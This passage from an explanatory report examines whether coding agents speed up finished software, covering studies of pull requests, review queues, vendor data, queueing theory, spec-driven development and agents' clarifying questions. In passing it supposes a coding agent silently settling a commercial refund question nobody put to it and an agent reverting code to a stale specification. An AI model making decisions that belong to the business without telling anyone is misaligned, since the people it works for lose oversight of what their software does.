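| Resolved issues with agents | no significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The November data run five months longer, so they include more experience with agents and stronger models. That probably explains part of the increase, but the sample must also have changed, because the period grew by only about 8% while the number of events grew by almost half and the number of firms fell by 63. Jellyfish describes a still earlier, preliminary version of the paper, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found no significant increase in the number of features shipped.

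The new estimate for resolved issues, 13.7%, is above the August version's upper limit of 12%, so the August result is weak support for the claim that agents leave finished work unchanged. The gap between code and finished work has persisted through the revisions. In the November figures, the percentage rise in resolved issues is a little over a third of the rise in pull requests. Among users of interactive agents on GitHub, the percentage rise in releases is a little under a third of the rise in pull requests. Issues and releases are different units, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both studies indicate that a sizeable part of the gain disappears after a developer opens a pull request.

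### Longer waits for approval

Chen and Stratton could observe part of what happened to those pull requests. According to Woodruff, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents. The wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%, the review itself took 58.5% longer, and reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change.

The average pull request grew by only about 6%, because the 44% increase in lines was spread over 35.7% more pull requests. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the August version, reports that reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request while the size of pull requests stayed flat. This suggests that reviewers received poorer drafts as well as more of them, but reviewers who had become more suspicious of AI-written code could also have requested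 more changes.

Firms also moved labour towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. In 2024, Microsoft's developers reported spending 11% of their week on coding and 5% on review. If firms started from those shares, the fall in coding would free about 2.5% of the week and the extra review would use about 2.2%, nearly all the time saved. The layered model assumes that people don't move between steps like this.

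The longer review times probably include pauses in which the author revises the code and the reviewer does something else, so they should not be read as hours of work. If reviewers were busy the whole time, 35.7% more pull requests at 58.5% more time each would more than double review labour, but the estimated increase is 43.4%.

Adding reviewers would not necessarily shorten the queue, because firms rely on people who already know the code. Someone familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. At the online shop, only one or two people may understand how the website communicates with the warehouse, and a new colleague would need months to learn this. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that person looked at the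 junior's work about once a week.

Although work shifted towards review, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment in the August version of their paper. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. Agents could therefore have eliminated one engineering job in ten without the study detecting it.

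### What the delays say about the bottleneck

At these firms, code arrives faster, waits longer for a reviewer and takes more work to review. We would expect this if review limited output, but a direct test would have to give some teams more review capacity and others none. Of these firms, 79.1% had adopted AI tools for code review, but people still did most of the reviewing. The GitHub study is evidence of a bottleneck somewhere after coding, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is review.

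Neither study measures specification directly. A Jira issue enters the data after someone has written it, and the discussions that led to it leave little trace. A poor specification can look like slow review. If nobody at the shop has decided what happens when a customer redirects a parcel that is already packed, the reviewer may send the code back. The records then show a long review and a request for changes, but the shop would gain more from a clearer specification than from a second reviewer.

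The data also don't measure accountability. An approved pull request shows that somebody accepted the change, but not who would answer for a failure. But rules about accountability can lengthen reviews. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company that now requires senior approval for any AI-generated code, after AI-generated commits caused outages.

Such rules could explain part of the delay, because a change waits longer when fewer people are allowed to approve it, even if it takes no longer to read. But reviews also took longer once they had begun, so approval rules would explain the whole pattern only if the senior reviewers were also slower or more demanding. Where a rule is the main cause, managers could shorten the queue immediately by relaxing it, if they were willing to risk another outage.

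Reviews can also change for reasons unrelated to a team's use of agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agents. After agents were introduced, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same changes occurred in the repositories without agents. Awan therefore attributes them to a wider trend.

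The opposite happened at the firms in the Jellyfish data. Woodruff suggests that companies which pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. Less disciplined teams might respond to additional code by reading it less carefully. No queue would then form, and any harm would appear later as faults in the software. A short review queue therefore doesn't by itself show that a team has enough review capacity.

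### Public repositories and measures of quality

Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal data to check how much they missed by observing only public repositories. In November 2025, their method identified 24.2% of all users of GitHub's autonomous agent and captured 72.9% of those users' activity with it. The users it missed may work differently. But Chen and Stratton found the same gap between code and finished work inside companies, so the gap is unlikely to exist only in public projects.

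Quality is harder to judge from either study. Demirer and colleagues had only indirect signs, such as ratings and downloads. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, with a slightly negative estimate. Woodruff interprets this as a sign that reviewers catch the additional faults before customers see them. If so, the slower reviews are useful, and a firm that simply approved changes faster would release more faults. But a misspelled label and a fault that stops customers from paying count equally as bug reports, and Chen and Stratton's paper contains no data on outages.

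*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 5,044 that people wrote for the same open-source repositories in the same period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. People did not have to write most of those fixes, because the agent that made the original change wrote 69.6% of them.

Those repairs can also inflate output measured in pull requests. When an agent's faulty change leads to a second pull request, the developer appears twice as productive as one whose change was right the first time. Some of the rise in pull requests may therefore be rework. If so, part of the gap between pull requests and finished software comes from coding and would remain even if reviewers had unlimited time.

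### METR's productivity trials

Studies of work records have to estimate what would have happened without AI, whereas a randomised trial can directly compare work with and without it. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The trial tested the tools of that time, so its result does not estimate the effect of current agents.

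METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data could not give a reliable estimate of the speed-up from AI. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most from it, the trial underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to join, and it could not measure time reliably when a developer ran several agents at once. Becker and colleagues thought it likely, based on conversations with participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

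METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later pilot, compared two models and so avoided the problem of asking people to work without AI. Participants were randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But participants were given the goal, and a computer could measure the result by timing the program. The pilot therefore shows how much a better model can speed up a clearly specified task, but not how much sooner a customer would receive a new feature.

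### Did stronger models bring more finished work?

The GitHub data also suggest that stronger models increase coding. Demirer and colleagues found that, among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were its leading models. The effect rose sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared on November 24, 2025. The researchers consider better models, rather than practice, the main cause because early adopters of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such increase as they gained experience. The comparison covers commits, so it doesn't show whether the additional code led to more releases.

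On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and until July 1 most developers who had used it in Claude Code had to work with Opus 4.8 instead. Yining Hua of Harvard found that developers merged almost as much work as before, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), another AI-generated article. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable rise in merged work, whereas starting to use an agent at all had a much larger effect.

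These results would make sense if review limited how much work a team could merge, or if most everyday tasks were easy enough for either model. The interruption also lasted less than three weeks, and some of the pull requests merged during it may have begun before it. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so developers may have lost less by switching to it.

METR found fewer signs of a bottleneck in AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment, which ended in October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck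 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These results don't contradict the findings on firms, because benchmark scores are a different kind of output from software that customers use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how much human review the faster research still required.

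## Finding the bottleneck in one organisation

Averages over hundreds of firms don't show where the online shop's own changes get stuck. The shop can find out using the theory of constraints, a method from manufacturing that Eliyahu Goldratt taught in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. *AI tooling may have solved coding, but not solutions delivery*, an article by the software consultancy Test Double, explains that at any time one or a few steps, called the constraint, limit the output of the whole system. Speeding up any other step only adds to the unfinished work waiting at the constraint.

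Goldratt's followers find the constraint, get as much as possible out of it, and slow the other steps to its pace. They pay for more capacity there only after doing this, and then look for the next constraint. If the organisation's constraint is its one experienced reviewer, it should relieve that person of other duties before hiring a second reviewer.

### Timing every step

The organisation should record when a request arrives, when someone decides what to build, when coding starts, when the pull request opens, when a reviewer first looks at it, when the reviewer approves it, and when customers can use the change. The repository already holds the middle timestamps, but often nobody records the first two. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) measures time from a developer's first commit. Larridin, which sells software for tracking delivery, describes a customer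 whose changes spent 62 minutes in review and 57 minutes waiting to merge. Neither figure would change if every request had first waited a month for a decision.

The organisation also has to split each step's duration into working time and waiting time. A two-day review may include only one hour of reading, in which case faster reading would save almost nothing. Reviewers can supply the working time by recording their hours for a few weeks.

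Finally, the shop counts the unfinished work in front of each step. Suppose it decides on and codes five changes a day but reviews only four, and it releases once a month. Its records for 20 working days might look like this:

| Step | Average wait before it | Working time | Number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | 15 days | 3 hours | steady at 75 |
| Coding | 1 day | 4 hours | steady at 5 |
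| Review | 3 days | 1 hour | grows from 2 to 22 |
| Release | 10 days | 10 minutes | grows from 0 to 80, then returns to 0 |

Review is the most likely bottleneck, even though changes wait there for less time than at two other steps. Requests wait longest for a decision, but developers always have an agreed task to start, so faster decisions would only add to the work waiting for the reviewer.

### Why queues grow so quickly

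Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the columns of the table:

L = λW

Here *L* is the average number of changes waiting at a step, λ is the number that pass through it each day, and *W* is the average wait in days. With 75 requests waiting and five decisions a day, the average wait is 15 days. A team without timestamps can therefore estimate its waits from these two counts. The law holds however irregular the work is, as long as the pile is about the same size at the start and end of the period. The pile before review is growing, so the law gives only an approximation there.

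Predicting how the wait will change when more work arrives requires a model of the queue. In the simplest one, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes the team can review in a day. A team that can review 10 changes a day and receives 8 takes half a day per change on average. At 9.5 a day, it takes two days. Arrivals have risen by 19%, but the time has quadrupled. Changes arrive irregularly, and reviewers who run out of work on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. The less spare capacity they have, the longer they need to catch up.

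The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution), and that the team works through one queue as a single fast reviewer would. It also assumes that people don't change their behaviour when the queue is long. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the queue grows without limit.

Real delays grow less because people react. A rise in pull requests as large as the one Chen and Stratton measured would turn 8 arrivals a day into almost 11, which is more than this team's capacity of 10. But the firms they studied moved labour into review, and the time to approval rose by little more than half. If the team receives 9.5 changes a day and raises its capacity from 10 to 12, each change takes 0.4 days, less than it did originally. If the team keeps its old capacity but someone rejects a tenth of the changes at a glance, each remaining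 change takes about 0.7 days.

Rework increases the number of reviews the team must do. If reviewers send back a quarter of everything they read, each accepted change needs 1.33 reviews on average. Eight new changes a day then require 10.7 reviews, and the team falls behind. The team should therefore record each return and whether the cause was faulty code or a gap in the specification.

The example also shows that output can rise while waits grow. When the team goes from 8 changes a day to 9.5, developers wait four times as long for a review. Longer waits therefore don't prove that review limits output; a queue that keeps growing is better evidence.

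### Finished changes that wait for release

Octopus Deploy, which sells tools for releasing software, argues that most teams are wrong to blame review. It asks how many changes have passed review but are not yet available to users. The higher that number, it argues, the less likely coding or review is the constraint. It also says that 92% of teams release changes in batches, but gives no source.

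Review is easier to measure than the steps around it, because the repository records every comment and approval. In LinearB's benchmarks, the wait after review can be much longer than the wait before it. In the third of its four performance tiers, a pull request waits 5 to 16 hours for a reviewer, while merged code waits 107 to 277 hours for release.

But a batch of finished changes proves less than Octopus Deploy claims. On the last day of the month, the shop has 80 approved changes waiting, but a second reviewer would still raise its output because the next release would include every change approved by then. Monthly releases delay changes without limiting how many get out. The shop can test this by counting the approved changes left over immediately after each release. If none are left, releasing doesn't limit output, but it does if the number rises from one release to the next, perhaps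 because an approval board can consider only 50 changes at a meeting.

The number of undecided requests is a weak sign that specification limits output, because suggestions are easy to make and a list of 75 may include many that the shop should never build. A better sign is that developers finish a task and have no other agreed task to start, or start on a guess and have to redo the work.

### Relieving one step

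These counts suggest where the bottleneck is, and an experiment can confirm it. The shop adds capacity at one step, leaves the others alone as far as it can, and checks whether more finished changes reach customers. For example, two developers might spend their afternoons reviewing for eight weeks. If the shop has several teams, it can choose at random which ones get the extra reviewers and compare them with the rest.

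Output in the first weeks can be misleading, because clearing the 22 changes already waiting raises it only once. The shop should measure output after those changes have cleared, and check that new changes are similar in size to earlier ones and cause no more faults. If output doesn't rise and approved changes start to pile up after each release, the bottleneck was at a later stage.

A failed experiment can also mean that the organisation added the wrong thing. Larridin lists other reasons for slow reviews, including unclear responsibility, competing priorities and rules that send too many changes to the same people. Two extra reviewers wouldn't help if the rules still required the same senior engineer's approval.

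### What the vendors' data show

Three companies have published much larger data sets, and each sells a remedy for the problem it describes. LinearB sells software that tracks engineering teams, automates approvals and reviews code with AI. Its benchmarks cover 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. At the 75th percentile, meaning that a quarter of cases were higher, it found:

| | Written without AI | Written with AI's help | Opened by an agent |
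|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 157 | 408 | 293 |
| Wait for a reviewer | 3.4 hours | 8.3 hours | 17.6 hours |
| Time in review | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |

In *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, a post on the company's blog, Pearson combines two of these comparisons to argue that reviewers can't keep up: AI-assisted pull requests are 2.6 times as large as unassisted ones, and agents' pull requests wait 5.3 times as long. But the two figures describe different groups of pull requests. The agents' pull requests are only 1.9 times as large as unassisted ones, while those that people wrote with AI's help are the largest and spent the least time in review.

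The long wait may have causes other than a shortage of reviewers. LinearB itself suggests that agents often do low-priority work and that nobody feels responsible for getting it approved. Within 30 days, teams merged 32.7% of agents' pull requests and 84.4% of people's. A firm could miss this difference if it relied on the review times announced in GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026), which leave out unmerged pull requests. LinearB compares kinds of pull request, so its data can't show whether agents delayed a team's other work or changed how much the team finished. Its monthly acceptance figures end in September 2025, before the current models were released.

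CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code. Its *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) uses 28 million automated runs from September 2025. Over a year, the median team's runs rose by 15.2% on branches but fell by 6.8% on the main version, and CircleCI concluded that most teams were writing more code and shipping less. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) compares March 2026 with March 2025 and reports a 7.7% rise on branches and no change on the main version.

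The number of runs can differ from the number of changes. An agent that fails its tests three times before passing produces four runs for one change, while a team that merges two changes together may produce one run for both. Bowley also notes in *More code, less delivery* that the average run in CircleCI's top 5% of teams lasts six seconds, which seems too short for any serious test. CircleCI didn't measure which teams used AI, so its data can't show that AI caused either trend, although CircleCI presents these top teams as proof that faster testing lets firms benefit from AI.

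Faros sells software for monitoring and controlling engineering work. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers over two years and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without review. But each developer also completed 33.7% more tasks and 66.2% more epics, or large features. This resembles the busy queue in the example, where changes wait longer but the team finishes more of them. However, weekly releases fell by about 11% in the tenth of the data set that recorded them, which suggests that teams finished less.

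Faros has no comparison group. AI use was growing during those two years, so the quarters of highest use are probably also the most recent, and anything else that changed would look like an effect of AI. Faros also published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out whatever stayed the same.

Some of Faros's figures are hard to reconcile. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, but monthly incidents by only 57.9%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. The percentages may be averages over different sets of teams, and a few teams that started with almost no incidents could inflate such an average.

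### DORA's surveys

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, relies largely on surveys. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses and concludes that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so strong teams benefit most. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) adds that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. Faros disputes the first finding, because quality in its data fell even at organisations with good engineering practices. It also argues that survey respondents notice problems months late. This objection is reasonable, but Faros has a commercial interest in making it because it sells the alternative to surveys.

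DORA published another report in May 2026, on the return on investment from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it describes a dip in productivity for one to three months before output climbs. A firm that looks for its bottleneck during those months could mistake a slowdown from learning a new tool for a lasting constraint. 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, writes that in DORA's model the share of changes that cause failures rises from 5% to 6%. The same post attributes to DORA the findings that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. Both figures match Faros's, so they are probably the same evidence rather than independent confirmation.

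### Common misreadings

Many firms count pull requests as output. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify more than doubled its monthly merged changes and then re-examined its quality controls. Review evidently didn't prevent the increase, but the number of merged changes doesn't show whether listeners received twice as many improvements.

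Another mistake is to compare teams that chose to adopt AI with teams that didn't. At the shop, the team that adopted AI may be building a new app while the other maintains the payment system. The app team would then merge more changes with or without AI. The shop can avoid this problem by drawing lots to decide who gets a tool first. If it is too late for that, it can compare early adopters with later ones, as Chen and Stratton did.

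Developers' own sense of speed is also unreliable. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down, but they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In LinearB's survey, 76.1% of engineering leaders said they had noticed measurable improvements, although 44.7% of organisations weren't formally measuring AI's effect. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The models improved over that year, so the fall may reflect higher expectations, different respondents or more time spent correcting AI's work.

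## Specifying what the software should do

The three hours that the online shop spends deciding on each change should produce a specification. A good one states the purpose of the change, the behaviour users will see, and the edge cases (unusual situations, such as an order that arrives in two parcels). It also sets limits on, for example, cost or the use of personal data, and includes the acceptance tests that show when the work is done.

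### Refunds within 30 days

Suppose the next task on the shop's list reads "customers may get a refund within 30 days". Before anyone can build this, the shop has to answer several questions:

| Open question | The shop's answer | Statement someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| When do the 30 days start? | The day after delivery | For a jacket delivered on March 1, the website accepts a request on March 31 and refuses one on April 1 |
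| Whose midnight ends the last day? | The shop's, in London | The website refuses a request sent from New York at 8 p.m. on March 31, when it is 1 a.m. on April 1 in London |
| What if an order comes in two parcels? | Each item has its own 30 days | If shoes from the same order arrive on March 10, the customer can return the shoes on April 5, but not the jacket |
| Must the parcel be back within the 30 days? | No, it has 14 days from the request | After a request on March 31, the shop pays if the parcel arrives by April 14 |
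| What is the refund for part of a discounted order? | The price the customer paid for that item | A customer who bought items for £20, £30 and £50 with 10% off gets £45 for the last one |
| Does the shop refund postage? | Only if the customer returns everything | A customer who returns one of three items gets no postage back |

Each question has at least one other reasonable answer. With two answers to each of six questions, 64 different programs would fit the original sentence.

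The discount question is the hardest. Suppose the shop gives 10% off orders above £80, so this customer paid £90. After a £45 refund, the customer has paid £45 for the two items they keep. At full price those items cost £50, too little to earn the discount, so the shop could also justify refunding only £40. If it refunds £45, anyone can get 10% off a small order by adding an expensive item and sending it back. Whether to accept that is a commercial decision that a developer shouldn't have to make, and a coding agent might make it without telling anyone.

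The statements in the last column can become tests. Many teams write them in Gherkin, a format with the keywords Given, When and Then. For example, "Given a jacket delivered on March 1, when the customer requests a refund on April 1, then the website refuses." The shop's manager can read this and object to it. A formal proof would need the rules written in a mathematical language, and fewer people could check them.

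### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

Software can pass all these tests and still disappoint customers, for example if most people who return shoes want another size rather than their money. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks software against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the user's needs.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* describes an exam-grading system that a university teacher built with a coding assistant. The specification required a report that showed students a checkbox for each grading criterion. The assistant built that report and it passed its tests, but students needed feedback they could read. It took two revisions to provide that. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) call this kind of failure "specification overfitting" in *The Specification Paradox*.

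### Spec-driven development step by step

In spec-driven development, a team writes a specification first and has an agent build the software from it. GitHub's Spec Kit is one of the best-known tools. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, and *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describe its steps, which for the refund rule would go as follows:

1. The team writes a "constitution", a list of principles for every change, such as never storing card numbers.
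2. A developer enters the refund sentence with the command /specify, and the model drafts a specification. The developer answers its questions and corrects the draft.
3. With /plan, the model proposes a technical design, such as where to store refund requests.
4. With /tasks, it divides the design into small pieces of work.
5. The agent writes the code one task at a time.

A person is supposed to review each step's result before the next step begins. Amazon's Kiro works similarly, with one document each for requirements, design and tasks. According to *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of such tools, the BMAD Method divides the work among agents with job titles such as analyst, architect and product manager.

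The tools differ more in what happens to the specification afterwards. Böckeler distinguishes three levels. Under "spec-first", the team writes a specification for one task and may then throw it away. Under "spec-anchored", it keeps the specification and updates it whenever the feature changes. Under "spec-as-source", people edit the specification and never the code. Tessl, which was still in private testing when Böckeler tried it in 2025, explored this level and marked its code files with a warning not to edit them.

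Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025. They also examined 266 active repositories closely and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made tools for spec-driven development. The toolmakers mostly wanted specifications to cover what to build and leave out how, but 77.6% of the specifications contained implementation detail. Most people used the method mainly for large new features and skipped it for small changes and urgent repairs.

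Agents drafted most of the specifications, and most of the interviewees who used the tools but had not built one either read only part of the drafts or had another agent review them. This weakens the method's main promise, that a person can control a large amount of code by reading a short document. If the same agent misreads the refund rule and then writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three will contain the same mistake, which a person would notice when reading the draft specification.

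The documents may also be long. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code.

Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team that posted its results on Reddit found that spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and took about twice as long as direct prompting. After months of use, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from the developer having to think before delegating. They propose comparing three groups of agents: those given a specification,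 those whose developer wrote one but withheld it, and those whose developer wrote none. If the first two groups did equally well, the document would matter less than the effort of writing it.

### An agent rebuilt from its own specification

The spec-as-source level depends on a larger claim, that the specification becomes the program and code becomes a build product. Programmers already treat compiled machine code this way. They rarely read it, and when something is wrong, they change the source and recompile.

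*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) starts from a 926-word specification of a coding agent, written by a language model. The specification covers the agent's commands, its error handling and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results. Monperrus gave it to Claude Code and told it to implement the agent in a single Python file. The resulting program worked without manual edits. Monperrus then gave that program the same specification and instruction, and it produced another agent. Both programs met the specification when checked by hand.

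Compiler writers use this kind of test too, and consider it a milestone when a new compiler can compile itself. Monperrus concludes that the specification is what teams should keep, and that reviewers should examine it instead of every line of code. Teams could then rebuild the code whenever a better model appeared.

The experiment shows that a few pages can be enough to produce a working program, but a coding agent is an unusually favourable case. It consists of fairly little code around a language model, which supplies most of its ability. Many coding agents are also public, so a model can fill gaps in the text with common conventions. It can't use those conventions to work out whether this particular shop refunds £45 or £40.

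Two programs that meet the same specification can also behave differently in cases it doesn't cover. Suppose the first version of the shop's software emails customers a return label, although nobody wrote that down. A rebuilt version might not send the label, and it would still pass every test. Monperrus suggests finding such gaps by giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing how their programs behave. For the refund rule, this could expose the £5 disagreement before a customer ran into it.

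Monperrus acknowledges that it is an open question whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. The company StrongDM has published a specification of about 34,900 words for a project called Attractor, without the code. Monperrus cites it as evidence that longer texts remain manageable, but adds that they are harder to check and more likely to contain contradictions.

### The objection that a full specification is code

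The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a text precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to turn into code, or something very like it. Her example is Symphony, a project for managing coding agents that OpenAI says it generated from a specification. The specification is a sixth as long as the program, and some passages are plainly program code. It also lists database fields one by one and gives a formula for the delay before each retry, which starts at 10 seconds and doubles up to five minutes.

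Even so, the specification wasn't precise enough. Gonzalez followed OpenAI's suggestion to have an agent build Symphony in any programming language, and asked Claude Code to build it in Haskell. The result had several bugs. When it ran without error messages, it still made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository.

This was one attempt with a model from early 2026, and a current model might succeed. Gonzalez's other example, which doesn't depend on models, is YAML, a widely used format for configuration files. YAML has a very detailed specification and a set of tests, yet most programs that read it don't fully conform.

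*On the success of 'natural language programming'* (Brooker, 2025) defends specifying software in ordinary language. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, whose parent company makes Kiro, points out that people have always specified programs this way. A customer asks for a daily average, the developer asks whether that means the mean or the median, and they keep talking until they understand each other. Agents can now take part in such conversations, so a vague first request can still lead to a good result. Brooker accepts that some software needs exact notation, especially where nobody would notice a wrong answer. An ambiguous prose description led to a common bug in programs that use Paxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement.

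Gonzalez's objection is strong against the idea of handing over a document and receiving a finished program, but weaker against Brooker's conversation, in which the text can stay incomplete as long as someone is there to answer questions. A specification also saves effort to the extent that any sensible choice will do. The refund of £45 has to be as exact in the specification as in code, but the shop has no opinion on how the program names its files or arranges its database, so the specification can leave those choices to the agent. A refund form probably has more such choices than a protocol like Paxos.

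Regenerating code from the same specification can also produce different results. Böckeler found this with Tessl and had to make the specification more and more specific to get repeatable results. Böckeler had earlier worked with model-driven development, in which engineers drew formal models of a system and used their own generators to turn these into code. That method never caught on for business software because it was too rigid. Böckeler fears that spec-as-source could combine this rigidity with the unpredictability of language models.

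### Specifications that go stale

Code and specification can also stop matching later. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a login session that should expire after 30 minutes. If the agent sets 60 minutes by mistake, the code is wrong. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, the specification is wrong. An automatic comparison can find the mismatch in both cases, but it can't determine whether to correct the code or the specification, so a person has to know what the team intended.

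Outdated documents used to mislead mainly people, who could check the code instead. Agents act on what they read. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days for Christmas but forgets to update the specification, an agent working on the refund page in January may change the code back to the old period.

Implementation detail makes specifications harder to keep up to date. Of the specifications that contained such detail, 75% named particular functions, files, data structures or library versions, which can change even when the intended behaviour stays the same. Specifications also become outdated when developers make small changes without updating them. One interviewee said that a small change could affect ten other features, whose specifications would then need updating too.

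How often specifications go stale is unknown. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues examined, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, but that does not necessarily mean they were neglected. Many of these files describe a single completed change and were never meant to be updated, and the count misses edits made before someone moved a file. Measuring staleness would require checking whether the software's behaviour had changed while the text stayed the same.

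### Finding out what people want by building it

Some needs appear only when people use the software, so they can't be specified in advance. The report on the exam-grading system separates "knowable" requirements from "discoverable" ones. Data protection rules were knowable, so the assistant drafted specifications and tests for them in advance, under the developer's direction. The form of feedback students could use was discoverable. Making a new version with an assistant took minutes, less time than working out the right form in advance would have taken.

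At the shop, the law on refunds is knowable, but whether customers understand that "30 days" ends at midnight in London is discoverable.

When code is easy to produce, specification is less of a constraint, as Brooks's case for prototypes implies, but someone still has to judge whether each version is what people need. According to the report, this evaluation became the scarce resource even in nearly ideal conditions, where the developer was also the user and the expert on grading and could judge a version as soon as it ran. Evaluation delayed the work mainly because nobody had asked for a check or the check had tested the wrong thing.

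Most firms won't be able to iterate this quickly. At the shop, the people who can judge a refund page are customers, the accountant and whoever opens the returned parcels, and their answers might take days. Prototypes also can't settle everything. If the shop tries out a refund rule that breaks the law, it may not find out until a case reaches court. The evidence is also limited, because it comes from one developer reporting on her own project. She saw similar patterns in a second application, but she built it in the same way with the same assistant.

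### Do agents ask when something is missing?

An agent that asked good questions could do part of the specifying itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten the descriptions of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out important details. Agents worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who knew the missing details.

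Without an explicit instruction to ask questions, the agents didn't ask the user anything. When the researchers required them to ask, every model solved more problems than it had from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own. Most models also struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones, which may explain why they didn't ask. The models tested are now old.

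Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested much newer ones on 100 tasks derived from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received the client's incomplete request and could question a simulated client for as long as it liked. It then had to build the software without further help. A task counted as passed only if the software passed every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67%. For two weaker models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could find out:

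| Tasks passed | No questions allowed | After the agent's own questions | With complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and about half of it for GLM-5.3 Flash. With complete requirements, Luna passed more tasks than the far stronger Astra did after asking its own questions, although a difference of eight points on 100 tasks could be chance. On these tasks, at least, a better specification may help as much as a better model. But models with complete requirements still failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so missing information was not the only obstacle.

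The scores without questions exaggerate the problem. The tests called each program in a particular way and required output in a particular form. An agent couldn't always guess these details, and a real client might not care about them. Agents were also instructed to clarify such details, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

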